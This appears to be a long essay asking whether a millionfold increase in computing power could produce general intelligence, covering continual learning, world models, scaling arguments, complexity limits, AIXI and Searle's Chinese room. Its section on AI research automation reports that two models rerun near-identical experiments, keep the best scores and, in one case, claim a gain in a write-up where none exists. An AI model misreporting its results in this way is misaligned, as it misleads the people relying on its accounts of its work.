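If pretraining stands in for evolution, as Amodei's comparison suggests, a fairer test would compare a child with a trained model facing something new. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the game levels. This is hard to reconcile with a general inability to learn quickly. However, Chollet's definition takes past experience into account, and Astra had vastly more of it than the people did. Learning a game with a few clear rules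 may also be easier than learning to do a job or maintain a friendship.

### Learning after release

Believers in scale often cite Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", but he doesn't think language models follow its lesson. In a September 2025 interview with Patel, he said that they mimic people and have no goals of their own in the world. He thinks a real learner acts, sees what happens and adjusts throughout its life. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake language models, because language models depend on human text, which will run out.

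Developers had already moved some way towards Sutton's position by using reinforcement learning, which accounts for much of the progress since 2024. But a model usually stops learning when its developer releases it, because its parameters are then fixed, so a mistake that a user corrects on Monday can return on Tuesday. Patel has compared this to teaching the saxophone to a series of beginners, sending each one away after the first mistake and writing instructions for the next.

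*Continual learning* means updating a model's parameters as it gets new experience. It is hard because each parameter helps to store many things, so a change that adds one fact can damage others. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues at Meta measured this damage in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). After they taught a model new facts in the ordinary way, its score on a set of older questions fell by 89 per cent. They then gave the model a large bank of memory slots and updated only the slots that the new facts used unusually heavily. The model learned the new facts just as well, but its score on the older questions fell by only 11 per cent.

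Most practical systems of 2026 keep written records instead of changing the model's parameters. Frieder's game-playing agents record the rules they have confirmed, the ideas they have ruled out and any useful scripts, and reread these files later. The winners of the ARC contest's paper prize let a model use code to search a complete record of what it had seen and done. Such records work well for rules that can be put into words, but less well for skills that take months of practice, such as judging which of a colleague's worries to take seriously.

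More compute could help by letting models take in much longer texts. A standard transformer compares each token with every earlier one, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. A million times more comparisons would therefore allow a text a thousand times longer, or a billion tokens instead of the million that leading models now accept. A billion tokens is about as many words as a person hears and reads in 80 years, at 26,000 words a day. A model that could use such a long record well might not need to change its parameters to learn from it, but models tend to use very long texts less reliably than short ones.

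In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), recorded in November, the interviewer still maintains that gaps in models' basic learning abilities "do in fact impair their productivity". This is one of the better-supported criticisms. Every office worker does this kind of learning, and AI systems still do it clumsily.

### World models and reliable reasoning

LeCun has called large language models an "off-ramp" on the road to human-level AI. He thinks an intelligent system needs a *world model*, an internal model that predicts the consequences of actions, and that text describes the physical world in too little detail to teach one. On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, he gave the example of an object resting on a table, which moves when you push the table. He said that nobody writes this down, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. By 2023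 ChatGPT was correctly answering questions about situations like this.

That failure matters because LeCun had claimed that no amount of scale would help, which is the kind of claim at issue here, and anyone could check his example. Text turned out to contain more indirect evidence about tables than he supposed. There is also direct evidence of internal models. Researchers trained a transformer only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and could then reconstruct the positions of the pieces from the numbers inside the transformer. On ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize observed Astra turning unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules, with its own shorthand for tracking the state of play.

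LeCun's case is stronger for movement in the physical world. His team's V-JEPA 2 (2025) learned from more than a million hours of video by predicting an abstract summary of what would happen next rather than every pixel. After only 62 more hours of robot recordings, it could plan movements for robot arms in laboratories it had never seen. Language-based systems have no comparable advantage in robotics. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil predicts that by next year AI will control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. AI had already solved famous problems in mathematics when Erdil made this prediction.

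LeCun has also argued that long answers must go wrong, because small chances of error at each token compound. This assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake. In the earlier example of a 1,000-step proof, a model that made a mistake on 1 per cent of steps had one chance in 23,000 of finishing correctly. If it noticed and corrected 99 per cent of its mistakes, its chance would be about 90 per cent. Reasoning models have learned to notice and correct mistakes, and more test-time compute gives them more chances to check their work.

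Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has criticised neural networks for similar reasons since the 1990s. He thinks they perform well on cases like those in their training data and fail unpredictably elsewhere, because they don't represent abstract rules. In one of his examples, which also appears in *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, a simple network is trained to copy binary numbers using only odd ones. Every odd binary number ends in 1, so when the network is given an even number, it still produces a 1 in the last place. A child would see that the rule is to copy. Training the network a million times longer on odd numbers would not correct the error.

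A method can therefore lack something that more computing power can't supply. In this case, though, adding a few even numbers to the training data would fix the problem, and so would using a network that treats every position alike. Whether large language models have the same kind of gap depends on what their training leaves out. Each time critics have identified a gap, developers have been able to add data or change the method.

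In 2025 Marcus drew attention to *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study in which researchers at Apple tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the solver moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The models could solve it with a few discs, but their accuracy collapsed as the number grew, even when the researchers gave them the procedure. Critics replied that n discs take 2^n − 1 moves, so 15 discs need 32,767, and that a model could write a ten-line program to list the moves. Marcus regards the second point as a concession, because programs are symbols and rules, which he has long said AI needs alongside neural networks.

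Marcus has a point, because AI systems now rely on code and proof checkers for much of their reliable reasoning. Case and Danger also scored higher on ARC-AGI-2 when they combined their symbolic program with a neural network than with the program alone. But the missing part turned out to be ordinary software that a language model can write and run itself. This supports his theory of what intelligence requires but weakens his 2022 warning that deep learning was "hitting a wall".

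### Proofs and inventions

AI's results in mathematics are the strongest evidence that it does more than repeat its training data. GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been open since the 1970s. The conjecture says that if cutting a single line can't split a network of points and lines into more pieces, some collection of closed loops covers every line exactly twice. A larger team of agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis.

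Yet OpenAI's researchers were puzzled when they first saw the same GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The model also did badly at inventing a training method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better method for the later stages of training, a task that human researchers had recently completed. Each model got 3,000 GPU-hours, a strong existing method as a starting point and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, which people had published after the two models' training data ended.

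On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, but this fell to 15 per cent after correcting for its much slower training. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although its write-up claimed a gain.

Both models also misreported their results. They reran nearly identical experiments and kept the best scores, although their own records describe this as misleading. More compute would make this failure worse by allowing more reruns. On average, the best of ten runs of a useless method will look about 1.5 standard deviations better than the method really is, and the best of a million runs will look almost 4.9 standard deviations better.

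Newer models whose training data probably included the human paper did better but still fell short. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly reproducing the published method. Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce it but stopped after several failed experiments. So the models had trouble both producing ideas and implementing them.

Other tests of AI agents doing research support the same conclusion. MINT Research describes CRUX, a Princeton project in which agents worked on questions from unpublished studies and the researchers who had done those studies judged the results. The agents managed the engineering, but the researchers rejected their papers. The AI company Prime Intellect let models run research projects on their own and found that none produced a fundamentally new method. It also found that the models differed greatly in which experiments they chose and how they interpreted noisy results, so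 weaker models' failures don't reliably predict what stronger ones will do.

A researcher can check a mathematical proof by computer in seconds and get a definite answer, but testing a training method may take days and give a result that varies by chance. This difference could explain the contrast even if AI doesn't lack any ability to invent. If so, progress would require both more compute, for larger and more careful experiments, and better judgement about which ones to run. But the Epoch AI experiment tested only two models on a single task, which is too little to show how much each would help.

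### The case for scale

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued for scaling in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), soon after GPT-3 appeared. He argued that once researchers have found a design they can apply uniformly and keep enlarging, "ever more sophisticated behavior will emerge naturally". Like Pachocki, he tied this to prediction: once a model has learned spelling and grammar, it can reduce its errors further only by learning facts, how people think and how to reason. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had trained it specifically to do so.

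*Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* notes that even GPT-1 was better than people at predicting the next word. Human-level prediction therefore doesn't bring human-level intelligence, and those who expect better prediction to produce it have to argue that prediction far beyond human level will. They may be right, but human performance at prediction can then no longer serve as the target.

Amodei's version is broader. In a 2017 document on what he called the "Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", he argued that clever techniques matter much less than a few factors: computing power, the quantity of data, its quality and range, the length of training, an objective that developers can keep scaling, and the numerical tricks that keep training stable. He told Patel in February 2026 that he still believed this. He sees reinforcement learning as another objective that scales and thinks it is following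 the same path as pretraining. He also suspected that the lack of continual learning might not be a barrier, because broad training and very long prompts could provide most of the same benefits.

Scaling results since 2017 support Amodei's view better than the view that progress would plateau early. But his list is broad enough to include major inventions, since a new objective or a way of getting better data can be one. Patel and Han found that better text contributed more than better training recipes. This fits his list well, but a critic could equally count the improved text as a new method.

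Patel's 2023 dialogue *Will scaling work?* gives the sceptic some good arguments. The sceptic says that if a model performs this poorly after reading what would take a person 20,000 years, even two billion years' worth of reading may not be enough. GPT-4 knew that Tom Cruise's mother was Mary Lee Pfeiffer but couldn't say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was. It could fix only 1.7 per cent of the real software problems in one test. The believer answers that performance has improved steadily over eight orders of magnitude of compute, and that no sceptic predicted what GPT-4 could do.

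The sceptic and the believer agreed that, with text running out, the matter depended on whether models could improve by practising and by generating their own data. The sceptic said that nobody had shown that reinforcement learning could add to a model's underlying abilities, while the believer expected a success rate of 1 per cent to rise to 10 and then 90 per cent. Patel gave a 70 per cent chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would produce AGI by 2040, and a 30 per cent chance that the sceptic was right.

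Within a year, reasoning models had begun to support the believer's view. Some doubt remained, because Yue and colleagues (2025) found that base models given hundreds of attempts could solve as many problems as versions trained with reinforcement learning. They concluded that the training mostly brings out abilities the model already has. That conclusion is harder to maintain after 2026, because a base model would take impractically long to produce a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations by chance.

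Patel changed his mind further in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), published in November. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Progress in mathematics was a major reason. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later one had solved a Millennium Prize problem.

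Patel quotes Toby Ord's objection that there is "very little evidence" that AI models "can ask powerful questions" or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel grants this but thinks it matters less in AI research, because AI companies would gladly take a thousand small improvements that nobody understands, whereas a long list of settled conjectures is of little use to mathematicians without understanding. The distinction is reasonable, but the models in Epoch AI's experiment were asked to invent such an improvement and failed. Erdil, who accepts much of Patel's picture, gives only about a 20 per cent chance of AI improving itself past every human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

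### What 76 per cent of researchers doubted

The figure sceptics quote most often comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Its 2025 *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research* surveyed 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics. Seventy-six per cent said it was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI.

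The result shows that belief in scale was a minority view among these researchers, but respondents could have understood the question in several ways. Anyone who took "current approaches" to mean ever larger pretraining runs had good reason for doubt, including Chollet's ARC scores and the shortage of text. If a respondent also counted reinforcement learning, long reasoning and the use of software tools, the methods in question were much stronger, but there was very little evidence about how far they would go, because reasoning models had been public for only six months when the report came out in March 2025. Academics also had no access to the unreleased models that company researchers could see. A respondent could also answer "unlikely" and still think that scale would achieve a great deal short of AGI.

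A researcher who doubted scaling could have been right about pretraining and wrong about scaling as companies now practise it. A 50,000-fold increase in pretraining compute barely raised scores on ARC-AGI-1, but a modest amount of reinforcement learning, with longer reasoning, then raised them by more than 60 points. Critics can accurately say that this took a new idea, and supporters of scaling can accurately say that the idea was old and began to work once scale had made base models good enough to get some answers right. It is unclear whether the next gap will close in the same way.

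Believers in scaling also have to keep their view refutable. If "scaling" covers every method that companies adopt in future, it will count as sufficient whatever AGI requires. A claim about a millionfold increase in computing power is meaningful only if it specifies which methods will use that power. The critics have the stronger argument if those methods are the base models of 2023. With the systems of late 2026, they can still point to slow learning from data, clumsy learning after release, and problems with physical skill and inventing new methods. The scaling formulas themselves suggest that a larger model would not be enough to fix the first of these.

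## Do the limits of computation stop scale from producing general intelligence?

Most researchers who think current AI lacks something expect a better program to supply it. Some sceptics argue that no program could, or that nobody could find the right one by learning from data in any realistic time. They appeal to the theory of computation, the branch of mathematics that studies what computers can do and how much time and memory they need to do it. If these arguments worked, they would settle the question of a millionfold increase in computing power without any experiments.

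### A faster machine of the same kind

Turing's idealised computer works on an endless tape of squares, each holding one symbol. The machine reads one square at a time and is in one of a fixed number of states. For each combination of state and symbol, a rule determines what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. To add one to a binary number, for example, the machine starts at the right-hand end and moves left, changing each 1 to a 0, until it reaches a 0 or a blank. It changes that to a 1 and stops, so 1011 becomes 1100.

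Turing showed that a universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine when given that machine's rules on its tape. He also proposed, as Bishop (2021) recounts, that it can compute every function we would naturally regard as computable. This can't be proved, because "naturally" has no exact definition, but no one has found a counterexample in ninety years. Quantum computers don't contradict it, because an ordinary computer can simulate them, though sometimes extremely slowly.

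Holloway's argument in Mind Matters depends on this result, and it is correct if time and tape are unlimited. With enough tape, a PDP-10 like Moravec's could perform the 10^26 operations of a large training run, but it would need about 3 trillion years, or 230 times the age of the universe. More power would not expand what that machine could compute in principle, but it lets people finish computations that would otherwise take too long.

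The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues in an essay that efficiency matters philosophically, not just practically, even once we know that something is computable. *Why cognitive scientists should care about computational complexity* (van Rooij, 2018) cites the essay as an inspiration and quotes its opening, where he makes this point. His view seems right for intelligence, because someone who needed a trillion years to answer a simple question would not be an intelligent conversationalist.

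Holloway also claims that people can always completely understand how a Turing machine operates, because its parts are so simple. But knowing all the rules isn't enough to know what a machine will do. A machine with five states and two symbols has only ten rules. In 1989 two German researchers found one that starts on a blank tape, runs for 47,176,870 steps and then stops. The proof that no machine of that size runs longer before stopping came only in 2024, because until then nobody could tell whether some of the others would ever stop.

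### Deutsch and Penrose

David Deutsch, a physicist who helped found the theory of quantum computing, starts from the same universality and concludes that human-level AI must be possible. In 1985 he argued that a universal quantum computer could simulate any finite physical system. A brain is such a system, so some program must make a computer do whatever a brain does. In a 2012 essay for the magazine Aeon, he wrote that nobody had found this program because nobody had a good theory of how people create new explanations. He compared trying to build AGI without such a theory to expecting skyscrapers to fly once they are tall enough.

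Universality guarantees that the program exists, but not that it would run in a reasonable time. Deutsch therefore needs separate evidence that computing power isn't the obstacle. Carlsmith's estimates provide some, since they suggest that existing chips may be fast enough to run a program equivalent to a brain.

Deutsch's other assumption, that people must understand intelligence before they can create it, is harder to defend. Evolution produced human brains without anyone understanding intelligence. Training has produced models that translate, write software and prove theorems, although researchers can't fully explain how they do it. Creating explanations may be different, and the failure of two models to invent a good training method gives Deutsch a little support. But he needs to explain why training, which searches through parameter values, could produce those other abilities and not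 this one.

Roger Penrose, a mathematician and physicist, denies that a program equivalent to a human mind exists at all. His argument, in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), uses a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The theorem applies to any set of axioms and rules that a computer can check and that is strong enough for basic arithmetic. Gödel showed how to construct a statement, G, that in effect says "these rules cannot prove G". If the rules are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction, they can't prove G, and so G is true. Penrose then argues roughly as follows:

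1. Suppose that a program could reproduce all of a mathematician's reasoning.
2. The program would amount to a set of rules with its own statement G, which it could never prove.
3. The mathematician can follow Gödel's argument and see that G is true.
4. So the mathematician can do something that the program can't, which contradicts the supposition.

The standard objection is to step 3. The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised it in 1960 against an earlier version of the argument. The mathematician can see that G is true only if she knows that the rules are consistent, and this would be hard to know about rules complicated enough to describe a whole human mind. Without that knowledge, she can conclude only that G is true if the rules are consistent, and the program can prove that too. The rules might also be inconsistent, since people often contradict themselves.

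Penrose's argument also requires the brain to use some physical process that no computer can simulate. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed quantum effects in microtubules, which are protein tubes inside cells. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that such effects would disappear within about 10^-13 seconds, far too quickly to influence nerve signals that last about a thousandth of a second. Hameroff and his colleagues dispute this calculation, but there is no good evidence that the brain does anything uncomputable.

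Penrose's claim is bolder than John Searle's, because Searle allowed that a program might behave just like a person without understanding anything. If Penrose is right, people should be able to do some things that no program can, and he expects to find them in mathematics. AI has recently proved several theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Penrose never said that computers couldn't prove hard theorems, so these proofs don't refute him, but nobody has identified a theorem that people can prove and computers can't.

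### Twenty more variables

A more practical argument is that the work needed to solve many problems grows so quickly with their size that even a million times more computing power hardly helps. Suppose a puzzle has *n* yes-or-no variables and a computer tries every combination. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) explains that this takes 2^n steps. Each extra variable doubles the work, and 2^20 is about a million, so a million times more power allows only about 20 more variables.

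The table gives the gain for several methods. In chess, a half-move is a move by one player, and a typical position has about 35 legal moves. Pruning means skipping lines of play that can't affect the choice of move. Ideal pruning reduces the number of positions to examine to roughly its square root.

| Task and method | How the work grows | Gain from a million times more compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
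| Try every setting of *n* yes-or-no variables | 2^n | 20 variables |
| Try every program *n* bits long | 2^n | 20 bits |
| Find the shortest round trip through *n* cities, best known method | About 2^n | 20 cities |
| Find numbers in a list of *n* that add up to a given total, best known method | About 2^(n/2) | 40 numbers |
| Examine every line of play in chess, *n* half-moves deep | 35^n | 4 half-moves |
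| The same, with ideal pruning | 35^(n/2) | 8 half-moves |
| Compare every pair of items in a list of *n* | n^2 | A list 1,000 times as long |

A million times more computing power would add only about 20 bits to the length of the programs that a blind search for intelligence could cover. If testing a program took one operation, 10^26 operations would cover every program of about 86 bits, or about 11 characters of ordinary text, and 10^32 would cover every program of about 106 bits, or about 13 characters.

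The last row is different because the computation it requires grows as a polynomial, a fixed power of *n*. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can *check* a proposed solution in polynomial time. One of these is 3-SAT, which asks whether some setting of *n* variables satisfies a long list of conditions, each involving at most three of them. If 3-SAT has a polynomial-time method, so does every other problem in NP, including the search for a mathematical proof of a given length. Most experts doubt that such a method exists, but nobody has proved that it doesn't. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) says he is 96 per cent confident that P and NP are different.

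Many theorists had also relied on a stronger assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, which says that the time needed to solve 3-SAT with *n* variables grows at least as fast as 2^(cn), for some fixed *c* above zero. If this were true, a millionfold increase in power could never add more than a fixed number of variables to the largest problem that could be solved, with any algorithm. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published proofs that the hypothesis is false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found its core algorithm with 14 million tokens of output and no human input. If the model uses a trillion parameters for each token, that took about 3 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a millionth of the computation used in a large training run.

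The new method makes little practical difference so far. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's version as roughly 2 to the power of *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), with an unspecified constant in the exponent. If the constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the exponent for a million variables is 0.97*n*, barely below the *n* for trying every combination. A 1985 method that Cook describes has an exponent of about 0.69*n*, and the new one would become faster only at about 10^26 variables. The discovery also doesn't improve on existing methods for the round-trip and adding-up problems in the table, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many extra variables.

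In November, however, Anthropic and OpenAI proved a narrower limit. Computing the permanent of an *n* × *n* table of numbers using only additions and multiplications takes an amount of work that grows faster than any polynomial. (The permanent resembles the determinant from school algebra, but with every minus sign changed to a plus.) Aaronson points out that the proven minimum still grows more slowly than an exponential. No shortcut that uses only these two operations, whether a person or an AI finds it, can reduce the work to a polynomial. A program that also works on the individual digits of the numbers might still do so, because the proofs don't cover that case.

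### How learning changes the arithmetic

These limits apply to people as well as machines. Nobody can compute the permanent of a large table in their head or reliably find the shortest route through 1,000 cities, so a machine could match human intelligence without solving the hardest cases of such problems. The limits also describe only the worst cases, and practical problems often have structure that a program can use. Engineers who check chip designs routinely solve satisfiability problems with more than a million variables, although trying every combination would take far too long.

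Learning can find that structure and leave fewer options to try. If a chess program learns to recognise the two most promising moves in each position and ignores the other 33, a million times more power lets it look 20 half-moves further ahead instead of four. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, beat Stockfish in 2017 while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions per second. In 2024 DeepMind researchers trained a transformer that played online at grandmaster level without searching ahead. Both programs used much of their computing power during training, to learn which moves were good.

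The same applies to proofs. Suppose that each step offers 100 choices, only one of which works, and a checker tests only the finished proof. A program that guesses at random can expect one success in a million attempts at a proof of three steps. If training raises its chance of choosing correctly to 90 per cent, a million attempts are enough for 131 steps, and at 99 per cent they are enough for about 1,375. The formula is

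number of steps = ln(1,000,000) / −ln(p)

where *p* is the chance of getting each step right. Extra attempts thus become much more valuable as the model's guesses improve. This is why the arithmetic of brute force can't settle what a millionfold increase would achieve, since some of the power would go into improving the guesses. It also gives no guarantee that training will keep raising *p* on problems unlike those the model has practised.

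### What unlimited power could do

With unlimited power, brute force would be enough to produce an agent that comes top on one formal measure of intelligence. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed this measure in 2007. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and write it as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is agent π's score. The sum runs over every computable environment μ that gives the agent observations and rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Environments with shorter programs count for more, and one whose program is 20 bits longer than another's gets about a millionth of the weight.

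Hutter had already described the agent with the highest possible score, which he called AIXI. At each moment it does the following:

1. It considers every program that could have produced everything it has observed so far.
2. It gives each program a weight of 2^(−length), so that simpler explanations count for more.
3. It works out how much reward each possible plan would bring under each program, and takes the weighted average.
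4. It performs the first action of the best plan, observes what happens and starts again.

AIXI scores highest because it maximises the weighted sum that the measure uses. It needs very little data. If the true environment has a program of 1,000 bits, AIXI's total prediction error over its whole life is at most about 1,000 bits greater than that of an agent that knew the program from the start. Unlimited computing power could therefore, in principle, fix slow learning from data, which is one of the better-supported complaints about today's models.

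No computer can run AIXI, however. AIXI would have to determine which programs will eventually produce output that matches its observations and which will run for ever without doing so. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can always tell whether another program will stop. A finite machine can only approximate AIXI, for example by ignoring programs longer than *l* bits and stopping each after *t* steps. Each decision then takes about *t* × 2^l steps of computation, so a millionfold increase in computing power again allows programs only 20 bits longer. More practical versions consider only a narrow family of programs and sample a few possible futures. A 2011 version by Joel Veness and colleagues learned simple games, including a small form of Pac-Man, but it gave up most of what makes AIXI universal.

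Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, call universal AI the endpoint of the continuum of machine intelligence and say that it is well understood in theory. A weak point of the theory is that the weights depend on the length of programs, which depends on the language they are written in. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that some languages make AIXI behave very badly. It may start out almost certain that any departure from a useless routine would end all future reward, and so never try anything that could prove this wrong. AIXI still counts as optimal, but only by a measure that uses the same strange weights.

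Anyone who accepts the measure with reasonable weights must accept that unlimited computing power is enough for intelligent *behaviour*, and that the program could be short. This refutes the claim that no amount of arithmetic could produce such behaviour. We can infer almost nothing from this result about a millionfold increase, because computing power would still be finite. A human brain can't do anything like AIXI's search, so human intelligence must consist largely of shortcuts.

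### A proof about learning from people

Most developers hope to find such shortcuts by training on data about what people say and do. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that such training can't produce human-like or human-level cognition in any realistic time. The paper describes an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under better conditions than any real developer. Her data contain no errors, she can sample them at random, and she may use any method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

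Her task, which the paper calls AI-by-Learning, begins with pairs of situations and human behaviours. She has to find a program, no longer than a given limit, that behaves as a human might in new situations. On average, the program has to do only slightly better than random choice, which would succeed 10 per cent of the time in a situation where a tenth of all possible behaviours were human-like. The required margin may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than the inverse of some polynomial, such as 1/n^2, where *n* is the size of a situation. She also doesn't have to succeed on every attempt.

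The proof connects her task to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone has a source of examples, each a string of bits with the label 0 or 1, and knows that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program always predicts the label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to decide which. The argument then runs:

1. Suppose that Dr Ingenia has a fast method that solves AI-by-Learning.
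2. Treat the strings in a Perfect-vs-Chance problem as situations and the labels as behaviours, and give them to her method.
3. Test the resulting program on new examples. If a perfect short program exists, her method will find one that beats chance. If none exists, it can't.
4. Her method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly.
5. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this kind of problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP. If those have no fast solution, even one that uses random choices, then Dr Ingenia's method can't exist.

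Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that attempts to reach human-level complexity will "necessarily consume an *astronomical* amount of resources". If so, a millionfold increase in computing power would make little difference.

The conclusion depends on two assumptions. The one about NP is fairly safe, and the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis doesn't affect it, because the new method still takes more than polynomial time. The problem is that step 2 applies a method for learning *human* behaviour to examples that may have nothing to do with people, as Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. The proof requires the method to work on data from any source that a fast program can generate. It therefore shows only that no fast method can learn from every such source, which theorists already knew.

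Guerzhoy shows how much this matters by replacing "human behaviour" with the labels in ImageNet, the photograph collection on which AlexNet succeeded. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that no fast method can learn to label those photographs. It would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones. Similarly, some 3-SAT problems are extremely hard, but computers quickly solve those whose conditions have only two variables each.

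Van Rooij has replied that the source of examples isn't completely arbitrary, because a fast program has to be able to generate them. Guerzhoy answers that this still allows plenty of data that no human would produce, such as situations paired with the output of a cryptographic scrambling function. Human behaviour is much more regular. Chess players follow the rules, and people writing English mostly follow its grammar. A learning method can also have helpful assumptions built in. AlexNet, for example, was designed to look for the same pattern everywhere in an image.

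Finding some part of human behaviour that is as hard to learn as arbitrary data might repair the proof. People can carry out algorithms, for instance, including ones that scramble their input. But they usually need pen and paper for complicated ones, and the written steps would make the procedure much easier to learn. Leaving those steps out would make the task artificial. Nobody could learn to predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret random key, but we can conclude little from that about whether AI can learn to behave like a person.

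Language models pose another difficulty for the proof because they far exceed its low standard. If the situation is a piece of text and the behaviour is the next token that a person writes, a random choice from 50,000 tokens is right once in 50,000 times. Models are right thousands of times more often, even with very long texts. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that text is only a small part of human behaviour and that their theorem is about how the required computation grows. But text covers a great deal of what people do with their minds, and there is no sign that it is as hard to learn as arbitrary data.

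The argument therefore depends on the assumption that human behaviour is as hard to learn as arbitrary data, which van Rooij and colleagues haven't proved. Guerzhoy acknowledges not having proved the opposite either. Even a repaired proof would show how fast the required computation grows with the size of a situation, not how much is needed at the size that human life requires. Evolution performed enough computation at least once, but Cotra's generous upper estimate of that amount is a billion times the computation in even a 10^32 FLOP training run.

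## Could any amount of computing power produce understanding?

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that learning to behave like a person would take more computing power than anyone could ever have. John Searle granted that a program might behave exactly like a person, but denied that it would understand anything. Aaronson (2011) argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that anyone who thinks AI is impossible in principle has to choose between these positions. A large enough table of stored replies could pass any conversational test of limited length, so a critic can argue only that passing takes astronomical resources or that it isn't enough for understanding.

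Someone who thinks computing power isn't enough to produce understanding would say that a system could go from failing most tests to passing all of them without getting any closer to it.

### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a book of rules in English. People outside pass him more Chinese characters, and he uses the rules, which identify characters only by their shape, to choose which characters to pass back. He doesn't know that the people outside are asking questions, or that his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

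Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, set the argument out as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Programs are purely formal. They manipulate symbols according to rules, without reference to what the symbols mean (syntax).
2. Minds have contents. A thought about an election is about something (semantics).
3. Syntax by itself is not enough for semantics.
4. So running a program is not enough for having a mind.

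The story of the room is meant to support the third premise. If the argument is sound, a million times more computing power would not produce understanding, because it would only let a computer manipulate more symbols, faster. Searle argued that doing many steps at once wouldn't help either. He imagined a "Chinese gym" full of English speakers, each doing the work of one unit in a neural network. One man could carry out all their steps in turn and still not understand Chinese, so Searle concluded that the crowd wouldn't either. In 1980 he wrote that a computer's understanding is zero, not partial like his own understanding of German.

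Searle believed that machines can think, since he considered the brain a biological machine. He left open whether someone could build a thinking machine from silicon. He thought such a machine would need the brain's power to cause mental states, and that a program couldn't provide this power, since the same program could run on beer cans strung together with wires and powered by windmills.

### Searle on raw computing power

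In 1999 Searle applied this argument to the growth of computing power when he reviewed *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, for The New York Review of Books. Kurzweil expected computers to exceed human intelligence within decades, and people to accept them as conscious. Searle granted him all the computing power he predicted, but wrote that more power by itself "moves us not one bit closer to creating a conscious machine".

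That is almost the claim about a millionfold increase, except that it concerns consciousness rather than performance. Searle distinguished two senses of "intelligent". In the first, a pocket calculator is more intelligent at arithmetic than its owner because it gives better results. In the second, it has no intelligence because it has no mental life. He did not dispute the prediction that faster machines would become more intelligent in the first sense.

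Searle accused Kurzweil of confusing a simulation with the real thing. He argued that a perfect computer simulation of a stomach can't digest a pizza, so there is no reason to expect a simulation of a brain to think. The comparison works less well for reasoning than for digestion, which has a physical product. If a program simulates a mathematician and prints a valid proof, the proof is as real as any other. Searle would reply that the marks are a proof only because people read them as one, which brings the dispute back to his third premise.

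Kurzweil replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books that he had always called computing power necessary but not sufficient. He expected the rest to come from studying the brain in microscopic detail and building something "functionally equivalent". Searle answered that this phrase could mean either producing the same behaviour or causing the same inner states, and that only the second would be enough.

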